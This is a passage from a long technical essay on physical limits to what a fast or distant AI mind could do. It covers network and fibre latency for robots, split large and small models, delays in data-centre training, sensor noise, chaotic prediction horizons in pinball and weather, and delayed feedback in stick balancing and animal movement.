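Fibre delays a signal by 5 microseconds per kilometre, so every 100 kilometres between mind and body adds 1 millisecond to the round trip. The table gives the shortest possible round-trip times and a rough judgement of what a distant mind could still do.

| Distance to the large mind | Shortest round trip | Tasks it could handle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km of fibre | 1 ms | Guiding almost any movement |
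| 1,000 km of fibre | 10 ms | Helping to catch a falling cup |
| 10,000 km of fibre | 100 ms | Conversation, gripping objects that stay still |
| From the Moon to the Earth | 2.6 s | Choosing targets, steering slowly over still ground |
| From Mars to the Earth | 6 to 44 minutes | Planning the day's work, diagnosing faults |

In the earlier example, the hand had to start moving towards the cup within 0.2 s. A signal's round trip to a mind 1,000 kilometres away would take only a twentieth of that time. If the mind were on the Moon, its command would arrive about two seconds after the cup had hit the floor.

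Delays on ordinary networks are much longer than the speed of light requires. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes a latency of 100 milliseconds for a business internet connection, long enough for light to travel 20,000 kilometres through fibre. In *AsyncVLA*, Hirose, Glossop and colleagues (2026) found that a robot waited between 0.28 and 6 seconds for a reply after sending a camera image over WiFi to a model on a workstation. The model took about 0.2 seconds of that to compute, and the network caused most of the rest. Light would cover 100 metres and back in less than a microsecond, so nearly all of this delay is a present limit that better equipment could reduce.

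Even the shortest of these delays would make the cup hard to catch. If the hand starts moving after 0.28 s, it has time to travel only about 14 centimetres, compared with 30 if it starts after 0.2 s.

### Splitting the work between two models

Hirose and colleagues tested a way for a robot to use a distant model without waiting for it. Their large vision-language-action model, with 8.27 billion weights, ran on the workstation about five times a second. The Edge Adapter, a smaller model with 76 million weights, ran on the robot's own computer eight times a second. This is Sandberg's layering on a small scale, with the slow layer located away from the robot.

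The robot sends each image to the large model with a timestamp. The large model interprets the image and the instruction, and returns a compressed description of what the robot should do, with the timestamp of the image it used. The robot keeps its recent images, so the small model can compare that image with the current view. If a pedestrian has stepped in front of the robot since then, the small model can change the path immediately.

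The researchers trained both models together and gave extra weight to examples in which the robot's best path changed between the old image and the new one. Such examples are rare in ordinary driving data.

They then ran two trials in each of ten cluttered places, sending the robot to goals 12 to 30 metres away. In each place, pedestrians crossed the robot's path in at least one of the two trials. A trial succeeded if the robot reached its goal without a collision.

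| System | Where it ran | Trials that succeeded | Average collisions with pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and small model together | Workstation and robot | 85% | 0.10 |
| The same two models | Workstation only | 30% | 0.50 |
| Original large model | Workstation only | 45% | 1.05 |
| A different small model | Robot only | 25% | 1.00 |

The first two rows show the effect of distance most clearly, because only the location of the small model differed. Moving it off the robot cut the success rate from 85 to 30 per cent. Both layers were necessary, since the small model working alone did worst. Training the large model also mattered. Success fell to 25 per cent when the researchers trained only the adapter.

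The split preserved most of the large model's understanding. In a separate test with unusual spoken-style instructions, such as moving towards one object along another, the combined system followed 75 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the original large model and 50 per cent for the small on-board model.

With twenty trials per system, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 17 successes and the original large model's 9 is substantial. The robot's low speed also helped. At its maximum of 0.3 metres a second, it travels 1.8 metres during the longest delay. A car at 30 metres a second would travel 180 metres in that time, and an on-board model would have to handle far more of the driving before new advice arrived. The method suits tasks in which the goal changes slowly and only the path needs quick correction.

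Other researchers have arrived at similar designs. *TIC-VLA* (2026) gives its fast model the age of the slow model's guidance and a record of how the robot has moved since, so the fast model can reinterpret the guidance from the new position. AsyncVLA needs access to the large model's weights to train the two models together. *AsyncShield* (2026) avoids this by using an on-board adapter that works with a navigation model in the cloud without changing it. *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (2026) runs slow reasoning and fast movement as separate processes even with no network between them, because a large model is often too slow to control a robot directly.

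*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared four remedies for outdated observations in simulation, with delays of up to 20 control steps. At long delays, the remedy that worked best was a small model that corrected the large model's planned action at every step. With a delay of eight steps, it still solved more than 90 per cent of one set of tasks. This supports keeping a small part of the mind on the robot, but does not show how large that part must be for work harder than steering and simple handling.

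### Delay inside and between data centres

Purely digital systems also have to wait for signals. Training a language model takes a long series of updates. In each one, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change the model's weights, and apply the changes. Within each update, the data has to pass through the model's layers in order. More chips can share the work of one layer or one batch, but they cannot start a step before the previous one has finished.

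Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate how far this restricts the size of a model. They measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for one matrix multiplication on an A100 chip, however small the matrices were. Sending a message between chips takes another microsecond or more, so they allow 9 microseconds per step. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs four multiplications in a row for each block, two on the way forward and two on the way back. One update therefore takes at least

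4 × 100 × 9 μs = 3.6 ms

A three-month training run has time for about 2.2 billion updates. With four million tokens in each batch, the model can train on 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough data for a model with 4.3 × 10¹⁴ weights, which would take roughly 10³¹ operations to train.

Long before that point, at about 10²⁸ operations, the chips begin to lose time because data cannot reach them fast enough. Adding chips still speeds up such a run, although each one does less useful work. Once latency limits the run's speed, adding chips no longer makes it faster. This is Amdahl's law again, with the waiting between steps as the fixed time.

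The barrier at 10³¹ could be higher, because it rises with the square of the batch size. DeepSeek v3 trained with batches of up to 63 million tokens, about 16 times the number that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. Batches of that size would raise the barrier about 250-fold if the number of layers stayed the same. Epoch AI expects very large runs to be able to use batches of 1.1 billion tokens, though this relies on a long extrapolation. Making models wider, with fewer layers, would also raise the barrier.

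Light covers 1.8 kilometres of fibre in 9 microseconds, so most of that delay comes from electronics and software. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold reduction is about the best that anything like present technology could achieve, and it would permit runs a hundred times as large. In the remaining 0.9 microseconds, a signal could travel 90 metres through fibre and back. Chips that exchange results at every layer would then have to sit close together, and the speed of light would start to constrain the building's layout.

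Distance matters much less between data centres, because they can exchange results once per batch instead of once per layer. Epoch AI worked through a plan for a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The propagation delay would be 24 milliseconds, while each batch would take almost five seconds to process. Sending the large volume of data would bring each exchange to about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, training would take less than 5 per cent longer.

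The network would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that it would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centres. Sandberg quotes an old saying among network engineers that money can cure a shortage of bandwidth, but the speed of light is fixed. Bandwidth is the larger problem in this plan, so money can solve much of it.

Developers already train models across several sites. NVIDIA split 3,072 processors between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart and trained at over 96 per cent of the speed of a single site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 among the models trained in more than one data centre, though their developers have not published the distances. Newer methods let each site make many updates on its own before sharing them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized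 training over the internet scale* describes a combination of such methods that reduces the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold.

A trained model responding to a robot cannot spread its delays over a large batch in this way, because it must run its layers in order for every token. With 100 blocks and two 9-microsecond multiplications per block, one token takes at least 1.8 milliseconds, which caps the model at about 550 tokens a second however many chips share the work. Faster links, fewer layers or a small model that drafts several tokens at once would raise the cap. Even so, most of a data centre's ten-million-fold advantage goes into running larger models or many models in parallel, and a robot waiting for one short answer gets only a small part of it as speed.

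## What sensors can measure and how far ahead a machine can predict

A robot's computer, whether on board or in a distant data centre, can use only the data the robot's sensors have already gathered, and gathering data takes time. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would experience a 10-millisecond camera exposure as a 100-second wait, and extra computation during that wait would not collect more light. Every measurement also contains some error, and some processes magnify small errors so quickly that even excellent measurements allow only a short forecast.

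### Light arrives in pieces

Light consists of photons, particles that reach a camera at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons in an average exposure, the count varies from one exposure to the next by about √N. The relative error in the measured brightness is therefore

√N / N = 1/√N

Engineers call this variation shot noise. *Night skies through animals' eyes* explains that it sets an absolute limit for eyes and cameras, however sensitive the detector is.

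Measuring brightness to 1 per cent takes 10,000 photons, and measuring it to 0.1 per cent takes a million. A pixel that receives ten million photons a second reaches 1 per cent accuracy in 1 millisecond and 0.1 per cent in 100 milliseconds. In light a thousand times dimmer, even 1 per cent takes a second. To collect more light, a robot can carry a lamp or use a wider lens. A lens twice as wide collects four times as much light. The robot can also add neighbouring pixels together, but the image loses detail. These photon counts assume that photons arrive at random, as they do from sunlight and lamps. Special laboratory sources emit them more regularly.

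Detail has a limit of its own. Light spreads out when it passes through an opening, an effect called diffraction, so a lens turns every point into a small blurred disc. Two points merge when the angle between them is smaller than about

θ = 1.22 × wavelength / width of the lens

Because of diffraction, a camera with a lens 5 millimetres wide can separate two points in green light only if they are at least 0.00013 radians apart, which is 0.13 millimetres at a distance of one metre and 13 millimetres at 100 metres. Seeing finer detail requires a wider lens, a shorter wavelength or a closer view, not a better camera chip. This puts small robots at a disadvantage, because they only have room for narrow lenses. A camera can locate a single point more precisely than it can separate two. By averaging over 10,000 photons, it can find the centre of a blurred disc to about a hundredth of the disc's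 width, or a micrometre or two at a distance of one metre.

Speed is harder to measure than position, because a camera has to compare at least two positions. Suppose each position measurement has a random error σ and the camera takes them a time T apart. The two errors combine to √(σ² + σ²) = √2σ, so the error in the speed is √2σ/T, which shrinks as T increases. The table shows the effect for the falling cup, if the camera locates it to within 1 millimetre and the hand needs 0.25 s to reach the meeting point.

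| Time between the two images | Error in the speed | Resulting error in the cup's position 0.25 s later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 1.4 m/s | 35 cm |
| 10 ms | 0.14 m/s | 3.5 cm |
| 100 ms | 0.014 m/s | 3.5 mm |

The most accurate of these estimates takes more than a fifth of the cup's 0.45 s fall. Taking eleven evenly spaced images over 10 milliseconds, instead of two, reduces the error by about a third. In dim light that gain disappears, because the same photons are split among more images and each image becomes less accurate. A machine saves more time by assuming that the cup accelerates at the usual rate instead of measuring the acceleration, although the same assumption misled the astronauts who tried to catch a ball in orbit.

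### Eyes, event cameras and fingertips

The human eye comes close to the shot-noise limit. Its rods, the cells for night vision, can respond to a single photon, whereas the cones used in daylight need hundreds, according to *Origin of Discrete and Continuous Dark Noise in Rod Photoreceptors*. Whether a person can consciously notice one photon is disputed. In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues, 2016), three volunteers sat in the dark and chose which of two moments had contained a flash. In 2,420 trials with a single photon, they were right 51.6 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent when they felt most confident. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and even a flawless brain would score only about 53 per cent, because only about 6 per cent of the photons produced a signal in the retina.

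Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024), in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, doubt the result. They consider its statistical support marginal, and when they repeated the experiment with more trials, people did no better than chance. Their recordings from primate retinas suggest a reason. The pathway that people seem to rely on for dim flashes passes on a signal only if at least two photons arrive within a group of about 2,000 rods. This loses single photons but also removes most of the noise. When the researchers asked five people which of two dim flashes was brighter, the participants came close to the best performance that shot noise allows. So the eye is near a physical limit in comparing dim flashes, whichever study is right about single photons. Vision is not near a physical limit in speed, since the brain area for visual motion lags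 50 milliseconds behind events.

Artificial sensors can be much faster. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second may take up to 33 milliseconds to register a change. In an event camera, each pixel works independently and sends a signal as soon as its brightness changes by a set amount. *Event Vision Sensor* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives response times of a few milliseconds in normal operation. A faster mode cuts this to between several microseconds and a few hundred, but adds noise.

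The pixels of an event camera slow down in the dark. *v2e* (2020) explains that light drives the current in the pixel's circuit, so in a dim scene the circuit responds too slowly to follow quick changes. In bright light, one design described in *Event-based Vision* (2019) is as fast as a camera with an exposure of 300 microseconds. In light a thousand times dimmer it is ten times slower, so each response uses only a hundredth as many photons. *Unraveling the paradox of intensity-dependent DVS pixel noise* (2021) explains the steep rise in false signals at low light. The circuit limits the speed in daylight, so a better one could be faster, but in the dark the shortage of photons matters more. Neither delay is important for a robot whose main model takes a few hundred milliseconds over each decision, but both matter to a fast controller.

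Touch sensors are much further from any physical limit. Many robot fingertips contain a small camera that films a soft pad from the inside as the pad presses against an object. If the camera takes 60 pictures a second, an object can slip for up to 17 milliseconds before the next picture shows it. Nerve endings in a human fingertip follow vibrations of several hundred cycles a second. Atomic force microscopes measure forces below a billionth of a newton, so physics permits a far finer sense of touch than robot hands have today. Engineers still have to cover a whole hand with sensors that survive knocks.

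### Properties that a camera misses

The light from an opaque object comes from its surface. If two sealed boxes look identical but one holds feathers and the other lead, a machine cannot tell them apart from their images, however well it reasons. It can guess from experience, or from a video of someone struggling to lift one of them, but to find out for itself it has to push or lift them.

A robot can work out a box's mass by pushing it and dividing the force by the acceleration, but the box must first move far enough to measure. A push of one newton gives a one-kilogram box on a slippery surface an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. After 0.1 s the box has moved 5 millimetres, and a robot whose camera locates it to within 0.1 millimetres can work out the mass to about 3 per cent. After 0.01 s the box has moved only 0.05 millimetres, less than the camera's error, so the robot has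 learned almost nothing about the mass. Pushing a hundred times as hard would give the 3 per cent answer in 0.01 s, but might damage the contents.

Friction depends on thin layers of dust, oil or water that a camera may not show. A robot can recognise a wet floor and expect it to be slippery, but it can't know exactly how strong a pull a particular grip will withstand until the object starts to slide. Cracks inside a beam are also invisible from outside. X-rays and ultrasound reveal many of them, and a cracked cup sounds dull when tapped, but these are physical tests too and need equipment next to the object. Measuring the exact load that breaks a part destroys the part, and tests on similar parts give only a likely range.

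A machine that reasons better can choose the most informative push, or combine the result of one push with what the camera shows about the object's material. But it cannot tell two objects apart if everything it has observed about them is the same.

### How errors set a prediction horizon

Some processes are forgiving. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, and an error in its starting position soon ceases to matter. Chaotic processes do the opposite and multiply small errors at a rate λ. An initial error ε₀ then grows to ε₀e^(λt) after a time t. A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the largest that the task can tolerate. Setting ε₀e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

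T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε₀)

Prediction time depends on the logarithm of the initial error, so making that error ten times smaller adds the same amount of time, 2.3/λ, however precise the measurement already was. If errors double every second, each tenfold gain adds 3.3 seconds. Shot noise makes the error in a measured position fall only as 1/√N, where N is the number of photons detected, so each tenfold gain takes a hundred times as many photons or, in the same light, an exposure a hundred times as long.

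Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, worked through an example for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. Three round discs with a radius R of 2 centimetres stand in a triangle, with gaps L of 5 centimetres between them, and a ball bounces among them without friction. Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance d. It then strikes the curved disc where the surface points in a slightly different direction, by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles this angle. When the ball has crossed the gap to the next disc, it is off by at least

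2L × d/R = 5d

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by five or more. The horizon, measured in bounces instead of seconds, is at most ln(Δ/ε₀)/ln 5. In the table, the tolerance Δ is 2 centimetres, the radius of a disc.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1.9 |
| 0.01 mm | 4.7 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom | 11.9 |

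Aiming the ball ten million times more precisely makes ten more bounces predictable. At one metre a second, the ball makes all twelve bounces in 0.6 s. Heninger says a superintelligence with sharper cameras and more exact machining might predict the ball's motion after eight bounces better than people can. But he argues that no intelligence could predict beyond twelve, because nobody can place or measure a ball more precisely than the width of an atom.

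That last step is too strict. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which Heninger cites, limits how precisely an object's position and velocity can both be fixed, and the limit is weaker for heavier objects. For an 80-gram steel ball at that speed, the principle would allow a forecast of roughly 22 bounces. LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, already registers mirror movements far smaller than an atom. The vibrating atoms of real discs would spoil the forecast earlier, so the practical limit is below 22 bounces. The correction hardly weakens Heninger's main point, because precision more than ten million times finer than an atom's width extends the forecast only from about half a second to one second.

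### Two weeks of weather

The atmosphere is the best-studied chaotic process. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that useful forecasts for the middle latitudes reach about ten days ahead, up from seven three decades earlier. To see how much further forecasts could go, they ran one of the best weather models in groups of ten runs whose starting states differed by only a tenth of the present uncertainty about the real atmosphere.

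In the runs that began on 24 December 2015, the forecasts for 15 days ahead differed about as much as randomly chosen weather for that time of year. One run had slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States. In reality, northern Europe was unusually cold and most of the United States had near-normal temperatures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that making the starting state ten times more accurate would extend forecasts by up to five days. Zhang told Penn State that the limit is about two weeks on average. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the study's methods and experiments. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) defends them.

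*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that in physics-based models, each improvement in the starting state extends the forecast by less than the one before. This happens because small errors first disturb clouds and thunderstorms, where they grow much faster, and then spread to larger weather systems. If every tenfold gain in precision added five days, errors would double every day and a half, and a starting state a million times better would add a month. If each tenfold gain instead added half as many days as the one before, even an endless series of gains would add only twice as much as the first. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, and it would limit how far ahead anyone could forecast, however good the sensors.

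A machine-learning experiment has challenged the two-week figure. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, a model trained on decades of weather records. They repeatedly adjusted the starting states to bring its forecasts closer to the actual weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. In a smaller set, adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and retained some skill until day 33. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in weather records. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly.

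Nobody can forecast this way, because the method requires the outcome as an input. The method also partly corrects for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could not use all of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference.

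Hassanzadeh and colleagues give another reason for caution. Weather models of this kind do not reproduce the rapid growth of small errors, because they learn from coarse data in which small, fast processes are smoothed away. They tested this on a simple artificial atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on the complete data showed rapid error growth, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on coarse data. Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. The version that advances a day at a time gives skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances an hour at a time, which has more realistic error growth, does so for two days.

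Newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts have not clearly solved the problem. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four of them from one starting date and found that they reproduced the early growth of small errors poorly. This was clearest in NeuralGCM-ENS, whose forecasts started with less than a tenth of the correct spread at scales of about 400 kilometres and did not diverge as they should have. The other three started with about as much spread as the atmosphere allows at that scale, so they had little room for growth.

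Vonich and Hakim compared their forecasts with real weather, so their result is hard to explain as an artifact of simulation. It is some evidence that large weather patterns could be predictable for longer than two weeks. But until someone finds starting states like theirs in advance, two weeks remains the better estimate of how far ahead a machine can forecast the weather, even with much better instruments than those of 2026.

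### Steering instead of forecasting

A machine often needs a particular result more than it needs a forecast. Heninger notes that professional pinball players avoid the discs and instead catch the ball with the flippers and shoot it up ramps that score points and return it to them. A reader commenting on a related essay, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argues that intelligence means acting to make the intended outcome likely, which does not require predicting everything.

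*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also show that humans cannot carry out plans in a chaotic world, which they can. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that chaos must keep a superior mind close to the human level, but it does not weaken Heninger's narrower claim that some particular forecasts are impossible for any mind.

A machine can steer a process if it can keep measuring it and is strong enough to correct it before the error grows too large. If errors double every second and the machine corrects them every tenth of a second, they grow by only 7 per cent between corrections, so the machine does not need a long forecast. Delays in making the corrections limit what this feedback can do.

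Avoiding chaos is often easier. A robot can carry soup in a closed container, clamp a part before drilling it, or put the cup further from the edge of the counter. Where it can't avoid chaos, it may still be able to rely on averages. AI Impacts points out that the statistics of a chaotic motion can be predictable even when its exact course is not. For example, an engineer can design a roof for the strongest storm in a century without knowing which year it will come.

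None of this helps much when the process is out of reach or too powerful. A machine cannot correct a thrown die in the air, and commands from Earth reach Mars too late to correct anything that happens quickly. Weather involves far more energy than a machine could match. In principle a small, well-chosen push could redirect a storm, but choosing it requires forecasting its effects, which is subject to the same limit on how far ahead the machine can predict. Opponents can also deliberately make a situation less predictable. Heninger suspects that pinball designers do something similar when they make the safe ramps release extra balls.

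Sometimes a task depends on a specific event that nobody can forecast. A robot in charge of a harbour may have to decide three weeks ahead whether to move the boats because of a storm. It can't divert the storm or know that far ahead whether one will come. It can move the boats whenever the season is dangerous, though most of those moves will turn out to have been unnecessary.

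## Controlling movement when feedback arrives late

Steering a process relies on feedback control, which means measuring how far something is from where it should be, acting to reduce the difference, and measuring again. For example, someone balancing a stick on a fingertip moves their hand in the direction the stick leans to bring the base back under the top. Because of the delay in the perception-action loop, the hand always responds to how the stick was leaning a moment earlier.

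The stick keeps falling during this delay, so a correction based on the lean the person saw is too small by the time the hand moves. The hand also keeps pushing after the stick has passed upright, because the muscles are still responding to the earlier lean, and the stick tips over the other way. If the delay is long enough, each swing is larger than the one before. Pushing harder then makes the swings grow faster, and pushing more gently lets the stick fall.

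### The shortest stick

Gravity accelerates a small lean φ at a rate aφ. For a uniform stick of length L, a = 3g/2L, so a short stick topples faster than a long one. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller bases its correction on the lean and on how fast the lean is changing, both as they were τ seconds ago:

φ″(t) = aφ(t) − Kφ(t − τ) − Dφ′(t − τ)

K and D, called gains, set how strongly the controller responds. K must be larger than a, or the correction is too weak to overcome gravity. K also has an upper limit, at which the stick swings back and forth without either settling or falling. Substituting a steady swing of angular frequency ω into the equation gives

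K = (a + ω²) cos ωτ ≈ a + ω²(1 − aτ²/2)

where the approximation holds for slow swings. The upper limit is above a only if aτ² is less than 2. Otherwise no value of K works. Replacing a with 3g/2L gives the condition for balancing the stick:

L > 3gτ²/4

With a feedback delay of 0.2 seconds, the shortest stick that can be balanced is 0.29 metres long. With a delay of 1 millisecond, it is 7 micrometres long, about a tenth of the width of a human hair.

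Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, give the same formula. They also cite an equivalent rule from the engineer Gábor Stépán, that the delay must be shorter than about 22.5 per cent of the time the stick would take to swing back and forth once if it hung from its end. The formula assumes small angles, a constant delay, a hand that can accelerate as hard as necessary, and exact gains. In Kovacs and colleagues' calculation, allowing for a 10 per cent error in K makes the shortest stick 2.4 times as long, and a 50 per cent error makes it nine times as long.

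Kovacs and colleagues tested the formula on 27 beginners, who used a computer mouse to balance a stick on a screen. The participants' own delay averaged about 270 milliseconds, the equipment added 122, and the researchers added up to 300 more. As the total delay grew, the shortest stick each person could balance for 20 seconds grew roughly in proportion to τ², and the fit was close for 21 of the 27. Everyone needed a longer stick than the formula's minimum. Errors in their corrections could explain the gap. On average, these would be at most 14 per cent in the response to the stick's angle, or 40 per cent in the response to how fast the angle was changing.

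Experts do better. In *Control at stability's edge minimizes energetic costs* (2016), Milton, Meyer and colleagues trained 66 students and studied six who became experts after 10 to 85 days of practice. To measure the delay, they had three of the six wear glasses that turned opaque for half a second, and timed the first correction after the glasses cleared. The delay was about 0.23 seconds, for which the formula gives a shortest stick of 0.39 metres. All six could balance a stick of that length for four minutes, and two could do the same with a 0.32-metre stick. Nobody managed a stick shorter than 0.2 metres.

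Two people therefore beat the limit for PD control, probably because their brains predicted the stick's motion. Feedback that also used the stick's acceleration would fit the results slightly better, but Milton and colleagues consider it less likely because people are poor at seeing acceleration. The evidence for prediction is indirect and may not apply to every kind of balancing. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* finds that people use ordinary delayed feedback to balance a stick on a cart that runs along a rail. It suggests prediction may be necessary only when a lot of sensory information is missing. On the fingertip, even the best expert seemed unable to detect a lean of less than about 0.8 degrees towards or away from the body. On a 0.56-metre stick, that lean would grow to 1.4 degrees before any correction began.

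### Limits on every controller

The formula for the shortest stick applies only to PD control. More general limits depend on how fast errors grow without correction. A small lean grows roughly as e^(pt), where p = √a. For a one-metre stick, p is 3.8 per second, so the lean doubles every 0.18 s.

Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, use a simple linear model to show how delay makes measurement errors worse. At the frequency where the controller performs worst, it amplifies them by at least

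e^(pτ)

The controller amplifies sensing errors by at least the factor by which an uncorrected lean would grow during the delay. If the lean would double twice in that time, the errors grow at least fourfold. PD control fails when pτ, the lean's growth rate times the delay, reaches √2, where the factor is 4.1. A controller that predicts the stick's motion can balance shorter sticks, but it still amplifies errors by at least this factor. For a 10-centimetre stick and a delay of 0.2 s, the factor is at least 11, so a fluctuating error of 1 millimetre in the tip's perceived position could make the tip sway by 11 millimetres.

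Leong and Doyle's bound also depends on where the person looks. Looking at the top third of the stick doesn't raise the minimum amplification, but looking at the middle triples it, because some movements of the stick barely shift its middle. The stick's weight makes little difference if the stick is much lighter than the person, so a 20-kilogram gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick.

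Bode's integral, named after the engineer Hendrik Bode, describes another trade-off. Let S(ω) be the effect of a disturbance with the controller switched on, divided by its effect without the controller. For a linear controller whose response fades quickly enough at high frequencies,

∫₀^∞ ln S(ω) dω = πp

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the controller reduces disturbances and positive where it makes them worse. If the process is stable on its own, the right-hand side is zero, so any improvement at some frequencies comes with an equal worsening at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another. If the process is unstable, the total worsening is larger than the total improvement.

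For example, a controller might reduce disturbances tenfold at frequencies up to 1 hertz, while its motors cannot respond above 5 hertz. It must then amplify disturbances between 1 and 5 hertz by an average factor of 1.8 if the process is stable, or 2.9 if it is balancing a one-metre stick. Delay makes this worse by narrowing the range of frequencies over which the controller can spread the amplification. Leong and Doyle prove a related bound for measurement errors that includes the delay directly. They conclude that a harder balancing task makes larger swings unavoidable, whatever the brain does.

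The data-rate theorem, which control theorists proved in several versions around the early 2000s, gives the minimum amount of information a controller needs. In one second, the uncertainty about the stick's lean grows by a factor of e^p. To stop it growing, measurements have to narrow down the possible values by at least the same factor. Each bit can halve the range, so the controller needs a rate R of more than

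R = log₂(e^p) = p/ln 2 ≈ 1.44p bits per second

If a process is unstable in several independent ways, the minimum information rates for each add up. Balancing a one-metre stick takes at least about 5.5 bits a second, and a camera delivers millions. That minimum only keeps the lean from growing without limit, and holding the stick nearly still takes more information. For balancing a body, though, delay is a much bigger problem than the amount of data.

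### How delay affects animals of different sizes

Animals face the same limits with much slower signals than those in a machine. More and Donelan (2018), in *Scaling of sensorimotor delays in terrestrial mammals*, combined published measurements with their own experiments to estimate the delay of the stretch reflex, the fastest nerve-controlled response in a leg. Their estimate, in milliseconds, is

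delay = 31 × M^0.21

where M is the animal's mass in kilograms. This gives about 10 milliseconds for a shrew and 180 for an elephant. For a mammal of 70 kilograms, it gives 76. Muscles account for around 70 per cent of the delay at every size, so faster nerves alone would help only a little. The largest part, the time a muscle takes to build up force, is also the least certain, because More and Donelan counted until the force peaked and a smaller force might already be useful.

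Large animals also take longer over each step, which offsets much of their longer delay. When a shrew sprints, its reflex takes almost half the time its foot spends on the ground. For a sprinting animal of about 200 kilograms, such as a large deer, the reflex takes nearly all of that time. If the deer steps into a hole, the leg cannot correct the error before leaving the ground. Elephants reduce the problem by running almost 90 per cent slower than the trend among smaller animals predicts, although bone and muscle strength also limit their speed.

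The reflex delay is only the time before the correction takes effect. *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits* (Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues, 2026) uses computer models to estimate how long the whole correction takes. In one task, an animal trips and has to swing a front leg 30 degrees forward. The paper compares a PD controller with feedforward control, which carries out a pre-planned command without checking the result. In this task, the command is to push at full strength and then brake at full strength.

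For a 70-kilogram animal, the model's formulas give a leg swing time of 0.49 s with feedback and 0.17 s with the pre-planned movement. At a full sprint, the leg has about 0.30 s to swing forward. Feedback is too slow at every size from 1 gram to 10 tonnes. With longer delays, the controller needs lower gains to avoid overshooting, so it cannot use the muscles' full strength. In the simplest version of the model, the leg takes about seven times the delay to settle within 2 per cent of its target.

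These models leave out prediction and the springiness of limbs, so they show how badly simple feedback would perform on its own. Real animals recover from trips, which suggests they also use other methods.

### Ways round the delay and what they cost

A controller can use a model of the body to estimate its present state from old measurements. In the simplest case, a single quantity x grows at a rate p while the controller applies a command f. Its predicted value is

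x̂(t) = e^(pτ) x(t − τ) + ∫ e^(p(t−s)) f(s) ds

where the integral runs from t − τ to t. The first term carries the last measurement forward through the delay. The second adds the effect of commands that the controller has sent since then. The factor e^(pτ) appears here too, because carrying the measurement forward magnifies any error in it. The prediction also misses any push that came during the delay.

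People can learn to predict well enough to stand despite long delays. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues describe experiments with a robotic balance simulator in which people learned to stand with 400 milliseconds of delay added to the body's own 100 to 160. Simple PD control would fail at about 490 milliseconds for a uniform stick 1.8 metres tall, which is roughly how a person can be modelled, so these people were at or beyond its limit. But prediction requires training, and a wrong model can do harm. According to research that Mohamed Thangal and colleagues cite, poor compensation for long delays could explain essential tremor, a condition that makes the hands shake.

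Pre-planned movement depends even more on an accurate model. *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* studies controllers that use efference copies, internal copies of the commands sent to the muscles. If the model of the body is accurate enough, the controller can follow an intended movement equally well however delayed or noisy its measurements are. In the paper's example, a top table tennis player swings in less than 200 milliseconds, but an arm takes about 160 milliseconds to respond to what the eyes see, so the player has almost no time to correct the swing.

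Springs and body shape can correct some errors without any measurement. A cockroach pushed sideways produces its peak corrective force much sooner than its nerves could, because its legs act like springs and dampers. A low body or wide feet can also keep a robot from tipping. But springs respond the same way whether or not a movement is intended, so they have to suit the disturbances the body will meet. Damping stops a limb from overshooting but also resists deliberate movement and wastes energy as heat. Damping helps small animals most, because larger animals' limbs are less damped and overshoot more easily.

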